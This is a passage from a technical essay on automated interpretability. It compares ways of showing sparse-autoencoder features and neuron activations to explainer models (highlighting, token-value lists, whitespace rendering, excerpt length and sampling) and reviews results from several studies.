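where *a_t* is the activation at token *t* and *a_max* is the highest activation on record. Negative activations become 0, and so does anything below a twentieth of the maximum.

The scaled values depend on whether *a_max* is the maximum for the whole feature or for one excerpt. The GPT-2 Small feature that Neuronpedia labels as sequential instructions has excerpts that peak at 6.08, 5.13, 4.40 and 0.83. Scaling by the feature's maximum turns these peaks into 10, 8, 7 and 1, which shows the explainer that the last excerpt, the fragment of "Intrinsic", is weak. Scaling by each excerpt's own maximum turns every peak into 10, so the values no longer show that the fragment is weaker than the newsletter sentence.

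The same scale is convenient for simulation. In the method from Bills and colleagues, the scorer assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is their probability-weighted average. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) still uses the token–value list for simulation, in a scoring prompt that puts each token on its own line, followed by a tab and a blank for the value. The values must be whole numbers from 0 to 10. The prompt's worked example is a vowel detector, with 10 beside "a" and "e" and 0 beside the consonants.

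Highlighting needs a threshold instead, because a token is either marked or not. Delphi marks tokens above 0.3 of the excerpt's highest activation. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, use 0.6, and EleutherAI used 0.7 in one case study. Applied to the three idioms in Delphi's worked example, these thresholds would mark different words:

| Threshold | First excerpt | Second excerpt | Third excerpt |
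|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 of maximum | over the moon | till the cows come home | than meets the eye |
| 0.6 of maximum | the moon | till the cows come home | than meets the eye |
| 0.7 of maximum | moon | cows come home | meets the eye |

At 0.3, the feature is clearly related to idioms. At 0.7, the explainer can still infer this from the surrounding text, but it could also look for a connection between the moon and cows.

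A threshold set relative to an excerpt's maximum activation always marks at least one token, even if the feature activates only weakly there. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* avoids this by using a fixed threshold for each feature. It uses the same threshold to decide which test excerpts count as active, so the explainer's marks and the scorer's grading share one definition of "active".

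Lee and colleagues mark tokens at or above the 90% quantile, roughly the top tenth. If they apply this to each 64-token excerpt separately, about six tokens are marked whether the neuron responded to one or thirty. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a quantile, but adjusts it so that the explainer sees at least three marked tokens.

### Five prompts for GPT-2 XL

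Lee and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. They tested the four renderings above on GPT-2 XL neurons, plus a fifth that combines highlighting with a token list. They suspected that the token–value list was hard to follow because numbers constantly interrupted the text. Its prompts were also long, averaging 2,338 tokens including the worked examples, which is more than half of the roughly 4,096 that most of their models could handle.

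They judged the explanations by simulation, by similarity to reference explanations, and by human ratings. The table shows the simulation results and the human ratings, which are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rendering | Tokens per prompt | Simulation, GPT-3.5 | Simulation, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token–value list | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Text plus token list | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
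| Highlighting | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlighting plus token list | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Highlighting plus values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

The column headings name the explainer models. GPT-3.5 explained 20 neurons per layer from each of two groups, and GPT-4 explained 10. One group was a random sample of neurons, and the other was a random sample of those whose original OpenAI explanations had simulation scores above 0.35. A version of GPT-3.5 was the simulator in every case, because simulation needs token probabilities and OpenAI's interface didn't provide them for GPT-4.

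With GPT-3.5 as explainer, all four alternatives scored higher than the token–value list, and the differences were statistically significant. Text plus a token list scored highest, and its lead of 0.04 is large compared with standard errors of 0.003 to 0.004. With GPT-4, scores ranged from 0.168 to 0.175, and no overall difference was significant.

For the similarity test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain 3,880 neurons and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its explanations and those of OpenAI's published ones. Explanations written from the token–value list averaged 0.847, while those written from the alternative formats averaged 0.872 to 0.880. The list scored lowest even though GPT-4 had written the published explanations from token–value lists, which should, if anything, have favored that format. But this test measures agreement with GPT-4, including any mistakes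 GPT-4 made.

A smaller test avoided that problem by using 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI designed with known explanations. With GPT-4 as explainer, similarity to the correct answer was 0.856 for the token–value list and 0.866 for text plus a token list. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.842 and 0.850, and plain highlighting did no better than the list. The standard errors were around 0.005, so these differences are borderline.

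Five of the paper's authors each rated explanations for one neuron per layer, making 240 evaluations for each explainer. They rated five explanations at a time without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and also picked the best. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, they chose text plus a token list 32.5% of the time and the token–value list 14.2% of the time. With GPT-4, they chose each 20.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice.

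Lee and colleagues used authors as raters because judging explanations takes expertise. They hid the prompts, but the raters still knew what result the team hoped for, and GPT-3.5's explanations may have had recognisable styles. Independent raters would have been better. Still, I don't expect rater bias to explain a difference of 0.8 on a five-point scale, especially as the simulation and similarity results went in the same direction.

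The second group of neurons was biased in favour of the token–value list. It included only neurons that GPT-4 had explained well with the original prompt, so some qualified because that prompt happened to suit them. On this group, GPT-4 scored 0.228 with the list and 0.225 with text plus a token list. On the random group, the order reversed, with scores of 0.121 and 0.124 respectively. All the human ratings come from the second group, so they have the same bias. GPT-3.5's gains appeared despite this bias.

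The GPT-4 results are weaker evidence that format doesn't matter than they first appear. Human ratings of 4.27 to 4.40 are close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for improvement. With text plus a token list, GPT-3.5's explanations scored higher in simulation (0.212) than GPT-4's (0.174), although the raters slightly preferred GPT-4's. This may be partly because the two models explained different samples of neurons. The GPT-3.5 simulator may also have been unable to use whatever was better about GPT-4's explanations, in which case it could have missed differences between formats too.

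### Intact text or fewer numbers?

Replacing a token–value list with highlighting both makes the text readable and removes the values. Highlighting plus values helps separate these effects because it keeps the text intact and still gives numbers for the most active tokens. The closest format to this without values is highlighting plus a token list.

With GPT-3.5, moving from the token–value list to highlighting plus values raised the simulation score by 0.026. Removing the values raised it by another 0.009, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the first step. Human ratings rose by about 0.35 with each step. With GPT-4, neither step helped.

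The first step changes more than whether the text is intact. Lee and colleagues describe highlighting plus values as containing the same information as the original list, but it gives values only for tokens above the threshold, so it leaves out the zeros and weaker activations. It also adds brackets. Showing the intact sentence followed by a value for every token would better isolate the effect of intact text.

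Adding a token list to highlighted text raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.189 to 0.207, even though the list only repeats words already in brackets. Removing the brackets but keeping the list worked at least as well. GPT-3.5 apparently made poor use of the information in the brackets. This problem could easily disappear with a better explainer, so these results don't establish that token lists are better than highlighting in general.

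### The comparison on Llama neurons

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce repeated the main comparison in 2024 while preparing to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave GPT-4o mini 10 to 20 top-activating examples per neuron, either as lists of tokens with their activation values or as intact text with double curly brackets around active tokens. The highlighted text produced higher simulation scores than the lists did.

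Choi and colleagues first tested this on 2,000 random neurons, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to predict activations from descriptions. The descriptions in its training data came from highlighted text, which they acknowledge may have given highlighting an unfair advantage.

Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, which they had prompted but not trained for the task. This was slower, so they used only 100 neurons. Highlighting again scored best. This result is more convincing than the first, though the sample is small, and they show the scores in a chart but don't state the size of the gap in the text.

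Another of their experiments, which scored human-written and automated descriptions with both simulators, gives some idea of how serious the bias might be. Switching from the prompted simulator to the trained one raised the average score of the automated descriptions from 0.38 to 0.61 and that of the human ones from 0.34 to 0.55. If the trained simulator strongly preferred the style it had learned from, the automated descriptions should have gained much more than the human ones. This is only mild reassurance, however, because the human expert had been able to revise descriptions to improve their simulated scores.

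This comparison can't separate the effect of keeping the text intact from the effect of leaving out the values, since it has no version with both highlighting and numbers. It also tests explanations mostly on strong activity, with 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones per neuron. Still, the result is useful because it comes from a different subject model and explainer, and from researchers who had no stake in the 2023 prompts.

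### Do values add anything to highlighted text?

Paulo and colleagues tested the effect of listing activation values by highlighting the active tokens in both versions of the prompt and adding the values to only one. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored a little over 500 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The table gives median scores, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Score | Highlighting plus values | Highlighting only |
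|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.73 (0.60–0.84) |
| Embedding | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.68 (0.58–0.79) |

Paulo and colleagues write that including activation values seems to raise scores slightly. Given the number of features and the variation between them, each fuzzing median has a standard error of roughly 0.008, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Comparing each feature's scores with and without the values would be a more sensitive test.

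Any average benefit from listing activation values is smaller than the effect of changing the corpus. In the same work, switching from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile raised the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.76. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average detection scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora.

EleutherAI had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. Giving the explainer extra information, including activation values, did not significantly improve scores. EleutherAI thought that the explainers were overthinking and concentrating on irrelevant details, and that their size or compression might be to blame. (Asking them to reason step by step didn't help much either.)

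Values also make prompts longer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, adding them to highlighting and a token list increased the prompt from 1,032 to 1,360 tokens. That was a serious drawback when context windows were 4,096 tokens, but it matters much less now. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their set-up, which includes values, can explain a million features for $200. At that price, it would be reasonable to include values even if they helped only a small minority of features.

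### Graded and dense features

Activation values are most likely to help when a feature's strength varies systematically across the inputs that activate it. For example, a feature may activate on many formal documents but more strongly on legal contracts, a difference that highlighting alone would not show.

Paulo and colleagues' experiment couldn't have detected this benefit, because it used only yes-or-no scores. Lee and colleagues used simulation, which can detect it in principle, and found that values didn't help GPT-3.5. But they used the original pipeline, which shows the explainer only a neuron's five strongest excerpts. Those excerpts often have similar peak activations, so the explainer may have had little gradation to notice. A proper test would need excerpts with a wide range of activation strengths and a score that depends on predicted strength.

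The explainer would also have to read the numbers correctly. Delphi's worked example for step-by-step reasoning contains a mistake. According to the example, activations are highest for the more common idioms in the first and third excerpts, but the second and third excerpts both peak at 8. The sample explanation that follows doesn't mention activation strength, so an explainer that followed this example closely would look at the values but leave them out of its explanation.

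Highlighting every active token can work poorly for dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. If a feature is active on 20 of the 32 tokens in an excerpt but strongly active on only two, marking all 20 would hide which two. EleutherAI suggests a threshold for such features, which works if the weak activity is unimportant. If the weak activity has its own meaning, a threshold removes the evidence for it, while listing values would show the explainer both the strong and weak activity.

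Neurons need a threshold for marking tokens more often than SAE features do. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, so even a very low threshold leaves most of the text unmarked. A GPT-2 neuron usually has some small activation, so the researcher has to decide how large an activation must be for a token to be marked.

Many features may have no pattern for any rendering to reveal. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B and found that for 155 of them, the top-activating examples were too varied to show a coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. If a better rendering can improve explanations only for features with a coherent pattern, an average over all features will understate its benefit for those features. For example, a gain of 0.04 on the 45 features, with no change on the other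 155, would average 0.009 across all 200.

Neither highlighting tokens nor listing activation values shows why a feature became active. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that highlighting activations often leads to explanations as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". A feature may be active on a full stop because of a name three words earlier, and a more precise activation value there wouldn't help the explainer find the name. The paper's method traces which input tokens caused the activation and shows those to the explainer.

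### Negative activations

The SAE features described so far can't be negative, but neurons can. In Llama 3.1, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

Here *z* is the model's internal state, *w_1* and *w_2* are learned weights, and the SiLU function leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers. Either factor can be negative, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

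Choi and colleagues found a neuron whose positive and negative activations are both meaningful. Its most positive excerpts mention the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and one has a timestamp with the offset −0500, which is US Eastern time. Its most negative excerpts mention Puget Sound, Portland and homes for sale in Washington state. On a scale from 0 to 10, the negative activations would all become 0, and the explainer would have no evidence that the neuron distinguishes west from east.

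Ordinary highlighting can't show the sign either. If a researcher highlighted tokens by activation size alone, eastern and western places would look alike, and "US regions" would be a sensible but incomplete explanation. Choi and colleagues collect the most positive and most negative excerpts separately and write a description for each group. This has more to do with how excerpts are chosen than how they are displayed, and it works with either highlighting or activation values.

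The sign of the activation may still not be enough. If *w_1 · z* is 2 and *w_2 · z* is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If they are −1 and −3, both inputs have changed sign, but the activation is still positive, at about 0.8. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) argue in *GLUScope* that the four possible combinations of signs can have different functions. Their tool shows separate examples for each combination and how often it occurs. An explainer that saw only the final activations could not tell the two positive cases apart.

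### Two kinds of mark

Some recent prompts convey a little about strength without listing numbers. Meng and colleagues put double square brackets around the strongest token and angle quotation marks around stretches that reach at least 60% of its activation. The idiom from earlier would become:

```
and he was over «the [[moon]]» to find
```

The judge is told to treat the strongest token as the main evidence and the other marked tokens as support. Marking the strongest token separately seems a sensible compromise, since it identifies the peak and keeps the sentence readable. But it doesn't show whether one excerpt has a stronger activation than another, because both kinds of mark depend on the excerpt's own maximum. Meng and colleagues use this format to filter existing explanations, not to write new ones, and they don't compare it with simpler marking.

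Other 2026 work also uses highlighting without testing the alternatives. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives GPT-4o marked tokens without values and asks for an explanation of fewer than 20 words. No one seems to have published a repeat of Lee and colleagues' five-way comparison with a 2026 explainer. GPT-4's results suggest the differences would be smaller with stronger models, but the token–value list has never had an advantage that would justify going back to it.

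## What goes wrong when spaces, line breaks or context are lost?

Highlighting and token–value lists can both fail when the active token is a space or a line break, because the explainer may see nothing there. Short excerpts cause a similar problem when the text that made a feature active lies outside them.

### Invisible tokens

In most tokenizers, a space belongs to the word after it. Choi and colleagues give these tokens for "Submissions are due September 1st":

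```
' Sub', 'missions', ' are', ' due', ' September', ' ', '1', 'st'
```

The space before "September" is part of the word's token, but the space before "1" is a separate token. A feature could be active on that lone space, perhaps because a number usually follows it. Line breaks are tokens too. When two spaces precede a sentence, GPT-2's tokenizer makes the first a separate token and attaches the second to the next word.

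Ordinary text handling can destroy these differences. If the software trims each token, a lone space becomes an empty string, and in a list of top tokens the word " art" looks the same as the "art" that ends "smart". If it joins the tokens with spaces, it adds breaks that weren't in the original text, as in "Sub missions" and "1 st".

The token–value list has a problem of its own, since the tabs and line breaks that EleutherAI describes as its separators can also be tokens. If the software writes a line-break token as it is, the token splits its own line in two:

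```
noon     0
.        0

         9
Tickets  0
```

The 9 is the value for the line break, but it appears to have no token. A literal tab from source code would look like an extra column.

People have the same difficulty. In a list of activations from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, a feature activates at 0.33 on "Forward", then at 0.49 and 0.94 on two tokens that appear as blanks. Only their ID number, 198, identifies them as GPT-2's line break. If a pipeline trimmed the whitespace from this excerpt, only the weakest of the three activations, the one on "Forward", would remain.

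### Photo credits or a blank space?

One feature from an SAE for GPT-2 Small has two labels on Neuronpedia. A user wrote 'whitespace after the phrase "The Chronicle"'. GPT-4 Turbo, working from a token–value list, wrote "separated or standalone photo credits and associated metadata in an article". Newspaper photo credits often end with the paper's name, so both labels could describe the same passages, but only the user's label identifies which token is active.

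A neuron in GPT-2 Small's last layer has a similar mix of labels. GPT-4 Turbo, again given a token–value list, described "format-related texts, such as instructions or addresses". The four labels that users uploaded to Neuronpedia are "the newline token", "space", 'the token " "' and "whitespace token following punctuation". Addresses and instructions contain many line breaks, so GPT-4 Turbo may have described the kind of text where the neuron is active without identifying the token itself.

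The users also disagree with one another, since a line break and a space are different tokens. Another Neuronpedia entry has seven user labels, including "a newline", "First character of a double space", "accidental extra space" and "the space before a word that starts with a capital letter". Most of these could describe the first of two spaces after a full stop, which is a separate token, looks like an accident and comes shortly before a capital letter. "A newline" doesn't fit, unless the display made line breaks look like spaces.

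These cases are only illustrations. Neuronpedia has no scores for the labels on the first two entries, and GPT-4 Turbo may have received the whitespace intact and overlooked it. Explainers do sometimes label whitespace features correctly. GPT-4o mini, also using a token–value list, labelled a Llama 3.1 8B feature on Neuronpedia "newline characters in the text". Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a different method, labelled another feature "newline character".

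For a Gemma 2 27B feature on Neuronpedia, the more plausible label came from the older format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a token–value list, wrote "newline characters with whitespace, particularly in code and technical documents". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using Neuronpedia's newer method, wrote "Effect, When, Tumour, Alkaline". These could be the first words of new lines, which Gemini may have copied from the newer method's list of tokens that follow each peak. The explainer and the format both changed, so either could be responsible for the difference.

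Neuronpedia stores the sentence "It appears the provided lists are incomplete" as another feature's label, which was generated with the same method and explainer. The list of top tokens may have looked incomplete because it contained only line breaks, or because a software fault had cut it short.

### When the line break isn't the active token

Losing whitespace can also hide a feature that is active on ordinary words. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break. Two of these features were active on the word "called" in one passage, one covering roughly characters 35 to 55 of a line and the other roughly 45 to 65.

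Take an invented feature of this kind that is active from the 26th character of a line onwards. With the line breaks intact, highlighting would show this:

```
The ferry leaves at nine <<and>>
reaches the island by <<noon,>>
weather permitting. <<Tickets>>
are sold on board.
```

The marked words are all at the ends of lines. If the software replaces the line breaks with spaces, the pattern disappears:

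```
The ferry leaves at nine <<and>> reaches the island by <<noon,>> weather permitting. <<Tickets>> are sold on board.
```

An explainer would probably guess something related to timetables. More excerpts wouldn't help, because the words have only their position in common.

### Making whitespace visible

A researcher can write whitespace as escape codes, replace it with visible marks, or put every token in quotation marks. Here is how each method would show "noon", a full stop, an empty line and "Tickets":

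| Method | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Escape codes | `noon.\n\nTickets` | looks like a literal backslash and "n" |
| Visible marks | `noon.⏎⏎Tickets` | adds clutter, especially if every space has a mark |
| Quoted tokens | `"noon" "." "\n" "\n" "Tickets"` | breaks up the text and still needs escape codes |

Paulo and colleagues print example excerpts with escape codes, so the word "Many" at the start of a line becomes "\nMany". Language models are trained on a lot of source code, so they should interpret this notation correctly. But when the excerpt is itself source code, a programmer may have typed "\n" inside a string. Unless the software also escapes the literal backslash, the explainer can't distinguish a feature that responds to a real line break from one that responds to those two characters.

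A page of feature examples from Stanford NLP marks every space with a low bar. This works well for code, where "▁▁▁▁return" clearly shows a four-space indent, but it makes prose such as "▁to▁petition▁the▁Government" tiring to read. The bar also looks much like an underscore, and some of the excerpts contain real underscores, including one in the function name "sum_rows". A language model may be less likely than a person to confuse the two, because they are different characters.

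Putting each token in quotation marks shows exactly where it starts and ends, which helps when a feature distinguishes " art" from "art". But it breaks up the text, making it hard to read in the same way as token–value lists, and quotation marks in the excerpt also need escaping.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the original line breaks and add a visible mark only where a whitespace token is active, as in `noon.<<⏎>>`. This keeps most of the text readable and preserves the evidence for features that depend on line position. Each excerpt then needs a clear heading, because an empty line inside one excerpt could otherwise look like the start of the next.

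No one seems to have published a controlled test of whitespace rendering that keeps the features, excerpts and explainer the same and changes only how whitespace is treated. The 2023 comparison of five prompts for GPT-2 XL didn't vary whitespace separately. A controlled test would also have to give the scorer readable whitespace. Suppose a feature is active on empty lines and the explanation says "empty lines", but the software removes line breaks from the test excerpts. In a detection test, the scorer would reject every excerpt and get half of a balanced set right, so a wrong explanation such as "photo credits" could easily score higher.

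### Broken characters and split words

Computers store most characters outside basic English text as several bytes, and a tokenizer can split those bytes across different tokens. Decoding one of these tokens alone gives a replacement symbol, "�". This symbol appears in Apollo Research's list of the output tokens a feature affects. GPT-2's vocabulary avoids this by storing each byte as a printable stand-in, but if the software prints the stand-ins without converting them back, the text comes out garbled.

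That seems to have happened to a GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia, which GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "symbols and special characters like 'âĢij'". The string is the stand-in for a non-breaking hyphen, and the feature's top two promoted tokens are both hyphens. GPT-4o mini wrote "special characters or symbols that disrupt the flow of text", which is how a hyphen would look if shown as "âĢij" mid-word. "Unusual hyphens" would probably have been a better label.

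Another Neuronpedia entry displays the Korean for "Korean athlete" as "íķľêµŃ ìĦłìĪĺ". One of its labels is "accented characters from different languages". This fits the garbled text, but Korean has no accented letters. Each of the ten tokens the feature promotes is a single byte that can only come after the first byte of a character, so the feature may be active partway through a character and help the model complete it.

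The usual fix is to decode the whole excerpt first and then work out which characters each token covers. If a token boundary falls inside a character, the software can mark the whole character. This would give the explainer readable Korean, but it would hide that the feature is active partway through a character. A short note that the token contains only part of a character would preserve that information.

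Choi and colleagues list characters split across tokens as a limitation of their pipeline. Their highlighting works token by token, and some Llama tokens decode to nonsense on their own.

Words split into several tokens also need care. For one Llama neuron, Choi and colleagues sampled five descriptions from GPT-4o mini. One listed word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and had a simulation score of 0.86, while another described mentions of stability and reliability and scored 0.08. The prompts used different samples of excerpts, so this isn't a test of rendering. Still, software that extended each mark to the whole word would make mistakes like the second description more likely.

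Showing the fragments doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. One explanation with a recent fuzzing score on Neuronpedia describes "fragments of words that have been split across delimiters" and gives scanning or encoding errors as a possible cause. It reveals almost nothing about the feature, though it may describe the prompt accurately. Telling the explainer in advance that tokens can be parts of words might help.

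### Chat-control tokens

Chat models use special tokens to mark the start of a text, the beginning and end of a speaker's header, and the end of a turn. Some neurons activate on these tokens. If an explanation includes the name of one, the scorer's tokenizer may convert it into the actual control token instead of treating it as ordinary text.

Choi and colleagues' simulator at first couldn't score descriptions that contained special tokens, because it used the same tokenizer as the subject model. They added four tokens to its vocabulary, each spelled like one of the special tokens but with extra vertical bars, and replaced the special tokens with these in the simulator's input. To cover such cases in the training data, they also added 109 neurons whose descriptions mentioned a special token to 2,000 chosen at random.

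Removing all special tokens, though simpler, would have left those neurons without their evidence. Removal is sometimes justified. Paulo and colleagues discard activations on the token that begins each text when they explain Gemma features, because they had learned that the SAEs weren't trained on it.

### How much text does the explainer need?

Even a perfectly rendered excerpt can leave out the text that made a feature active. In a model like GPT-2, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so half the text in a window centred on the active token can't have influenced the activation. The later text can still show what the feature helps to predict.

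The explainer in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* receives only five tokens before the active one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) centres each excerpt on the active token with 32 tokens of surrounding context, which is probably plenty for identifying a language, since a few words are usually enough. Choi and colleagues use 95 tokens, but the first 30 are a standard chat header.

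Paulo and colleagues let the active token fall anywhere in a 32-token excerpt, so it may have 31 tokens before it or none. They also tried excerpts of 16 and 64 tokens, with these median scores:

| Excerpt length | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 32 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 64 tokens | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

They conclude that length did not significantly change the scores. But the fall in the detection score at 64 tokens is about a sixth of the gap between the scores of a random explanation and a typical one, which isn't trivial. Longer excerpts may have misled Llama 3.1 70B with more irrelevant detail. If the test excerpts were also longer, the scorer would have had the same problem.

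Either way, the result is weak evidence about features that need more context. *Tokenized SAEs* argues that SAEs tend to learn features for single tokens and short phrases, because these recur in training text far more often than any particular long-range pattern. Sixteen tokens are enough for most such features. If 5% of features needed 64 tokens and their explanations improved greatly with the longer context, the median would hardly change.

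Suppose a feature is active on a surname only when the person has already appeared in the text. If the first mention is 50 tokens earlier, a 32-token excerpt leaves it out, and the explainer will probably write "surnames". A scorer given equally short excerpts can't see the repetition either, so even the correct explanation would do badly. Gurnee and colleagues' line-position features can have the same problem. The researchers tested lines of up to 150 characters, which is more than 32 tokens of ordinary English, so a 32-token excerpt may leave out the previous line break.

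Some features never activate in the text from which excerpts are cut. Paulo and colleagues used 256-token stretches, much shorter than the 1,024 tokens used to train the SAEs. With 1,024-token stretches, the share of features in the larger Gemma SAE that never activated fell from 15% to 5%. Some of this drop could come from features that need several hundred tokens of earlier text to activate.

Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to handle long-range features poorly and left them for future work. Longer excerpts would have meant showing fewer examples or paying for a stronger explainer. Forty excerpts of 256 tokens total 10,240 tokens, eight times as many as they used. Current models can easily read that much, but the extra cost adds up over millions of features. Paulo and colleagues also note that cheap scoring makes it easy to filter out bad explanations. Such filtering could discard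 a long-range feature as uninterpretable when its score was low only because its excerpts were too short.

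## Should the explainer see the strongest examples or a wider sample?

A feature may be active in thousands of excerpts, but the explainer usually sees fewer than 50 of them. Bills and colleagues showed it the five strongest, where the pattern should be clearest. Later comparisons found that a wider sample produces slightly better explanations on average, but the tests so far have given wider samples an advantage. A wider sample can also produce much worse explanations for individual features.

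### Four ways to choose excerpts

Take an invented feature that is active in 16 excerpts:

| Peak activations | What the excerpts are about |
|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9, 8 | volcanic eruptions |
| 6, 4, 3, 3 | earthquakes and floods |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | house fires and car crashes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | dinner parties that went badly |

If the prompt has room for four excerpts, there are four common ways to choose them:

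| Method | Rule | A possible selection |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | take the *k* highest peaks (here *k* = 4) | 10, 9, 9, 8 |
| Uniform random | give every active excerpt the same chance | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Quantile | sort by peak, divide into equal groups, take the same number from each | 9, 4, 2, 1 |
| Importance-weighted | make each excerpt's chance proportional to its activation | 10, 8, 4, 2 |

"Random" here means random among the active excerpts, since a random draw from the whole corpus would contain almost no activity.

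An explainer that sees the top four will probably write "volcanic eruptions". From the quantile sample, it might write "things going badly wrong".

Random and quantile sampling both give each excerpt a one-in-four chance of being chosen here, but only quantile sampling guarantees an even spread. A random draw of four would miss the eruptions completely 27% of the time. But with 40 excerpts from a large set, a random draw would miss the strongest tenth only about 1.5% of the time, so the two methods should lead to similar explanations.

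Importance weighting favours strong excerpts without excluding weak ones. The eruptions account for 36 of the 64 units of peak activation, so the first excerpt drawn has a 56% chance of being about an eruption and a 6% chance of being about a dinner party. SAEBench combines importance weighting with top-k. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the explainer sees the ten strongest excerpts and five importance-weighted ones from the rest, each 21 tokens long.

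### What the comparisons found

In 2024, EleutherAI tested several ways of choosing examples of SAE features from GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. The explainer saw the top 10, 20 or 40 examples, a random draw from the top 200, a random draw from all active examples, or a half-and-half mixture of those two draws. On GPT-2, explanations written from the top examples alone were too narrow to fit excerpts with weaker activations, and they scored lower than explanations written from the whole range.

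Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on their usual 500 or so Gemma 2 9B features, with 40 excerpts in each prompt and Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer. They tested every explanation on excerpts from each tenth of the activation range, plus random excerpts where the feature was inactive. The table gives median scores. For each method and type of score, the middle half of the features' scores spans about 0.2.

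| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Random and quantile sampling scored about the same, as expected. Quantile and top examples differed by 0.04 on fuzzing, about a sixth of the difference between a random explanation and a typical one. With this many features, the fuzzing difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.02 difference on detection could be.

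Explanations written from top examples were better than those written from wider samples at rejecting inactive excerpts, but they recognised fewer of the active ones, especially in the weakest tenths by activation strength. Explanations from wider samples were also less accurate on weak excerpts, but the drop was smaller.

Embedding scores rank the methods in the opposite order, although the test excerpts came from the same range. One likely reason is that embedding scoring only ranks excerpts by how closely they resemble the explanation. Suppose a feature activates on text about eruptions and earthquakes, but its explanation is just "volcanic eruptions". In a detection test, a careful scorer should answer no to an excerpt about an earthquake, which counts as a mistake. In an embedding test, that excerpt only has to resemble the explanation more than a mortgage advert does, so a narrow explanation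 on the right topic can score well. Wider samples can also lead to explanations about grammar or long lists of possibilities, which don't closely resemble any particular excerpt.

The reversal suggests that explanations written from top examples often identify the right topic but describe it too narrowly. It isn't strong evidence that top examples produce better explanations, because embedding scores matched human ratings much less closely than fuzzing scores did.

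### "Buffer" and leftovers

The medians hide large differences between features, and Paulo and colleagues give an example in each direction.

The explanation written from one feature's top examples described a buffer as something that separates or protects, such as a physical barrier or a buffer in chemistry or computing. The explanation written from a sample of the whole activation range also included zones, cushions, and "buff, buffs, or Buffy". This wider explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. The feature probably responds to the letters "buff" regardless of meaning, and its strongest excerpts mostly contained "buffer". If so, "words beginning with 'buff'" would have been a better label than either explanation.

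For the other feature, the explainer given the top examples wrote an explanation about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it. This explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given the wider sample, the explainer wrote that the tokens often come before or after "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". That describes most English text, and it scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to chance.

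The food explanation scored 0.89 on excerpts from every tenth of the activation range, so even the weaker excerpts must mostly have been recognisable as food-related. The wider sample probably contained the pattern, then, but Llama 3.1 70B missed it, and a better explainer might have found it. In the buffer case, the top examples probably contained little or no sign of "Buffy", so a better explainer probably wouldn't have helped.

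A pipeline could write an explanation from each sample and keep the one that scores higher. Most of the cost would be scoring, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scoring costs nearly 30 times as much as writing the explanation, even with only 100 test excerpts. The chosen explanation would also need a final score on fresh excerpts, because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to be too high by chance.

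### Does the wider sample win because it matches the test?

EleutherAI said its result "makes sense" because scores should rise when the explainer sees examples that match those used in the test. Paulo and colleagues likewise expect wider sampling to lose its advantage when the test uses only the strongest excerpts.

The disaster feature shows how this works. Suppose the test has equal numbers of active and random inactive excerpts, and a quarter of the inactive ones happen to be about something going badly wrong, though none mention volcanoes. A scorer that follows each explanation literally would get these results:

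| Explanation | Active excerpts of all strengths | Only the strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| "volcanic eruptions" | 0.63 | 1.00 |
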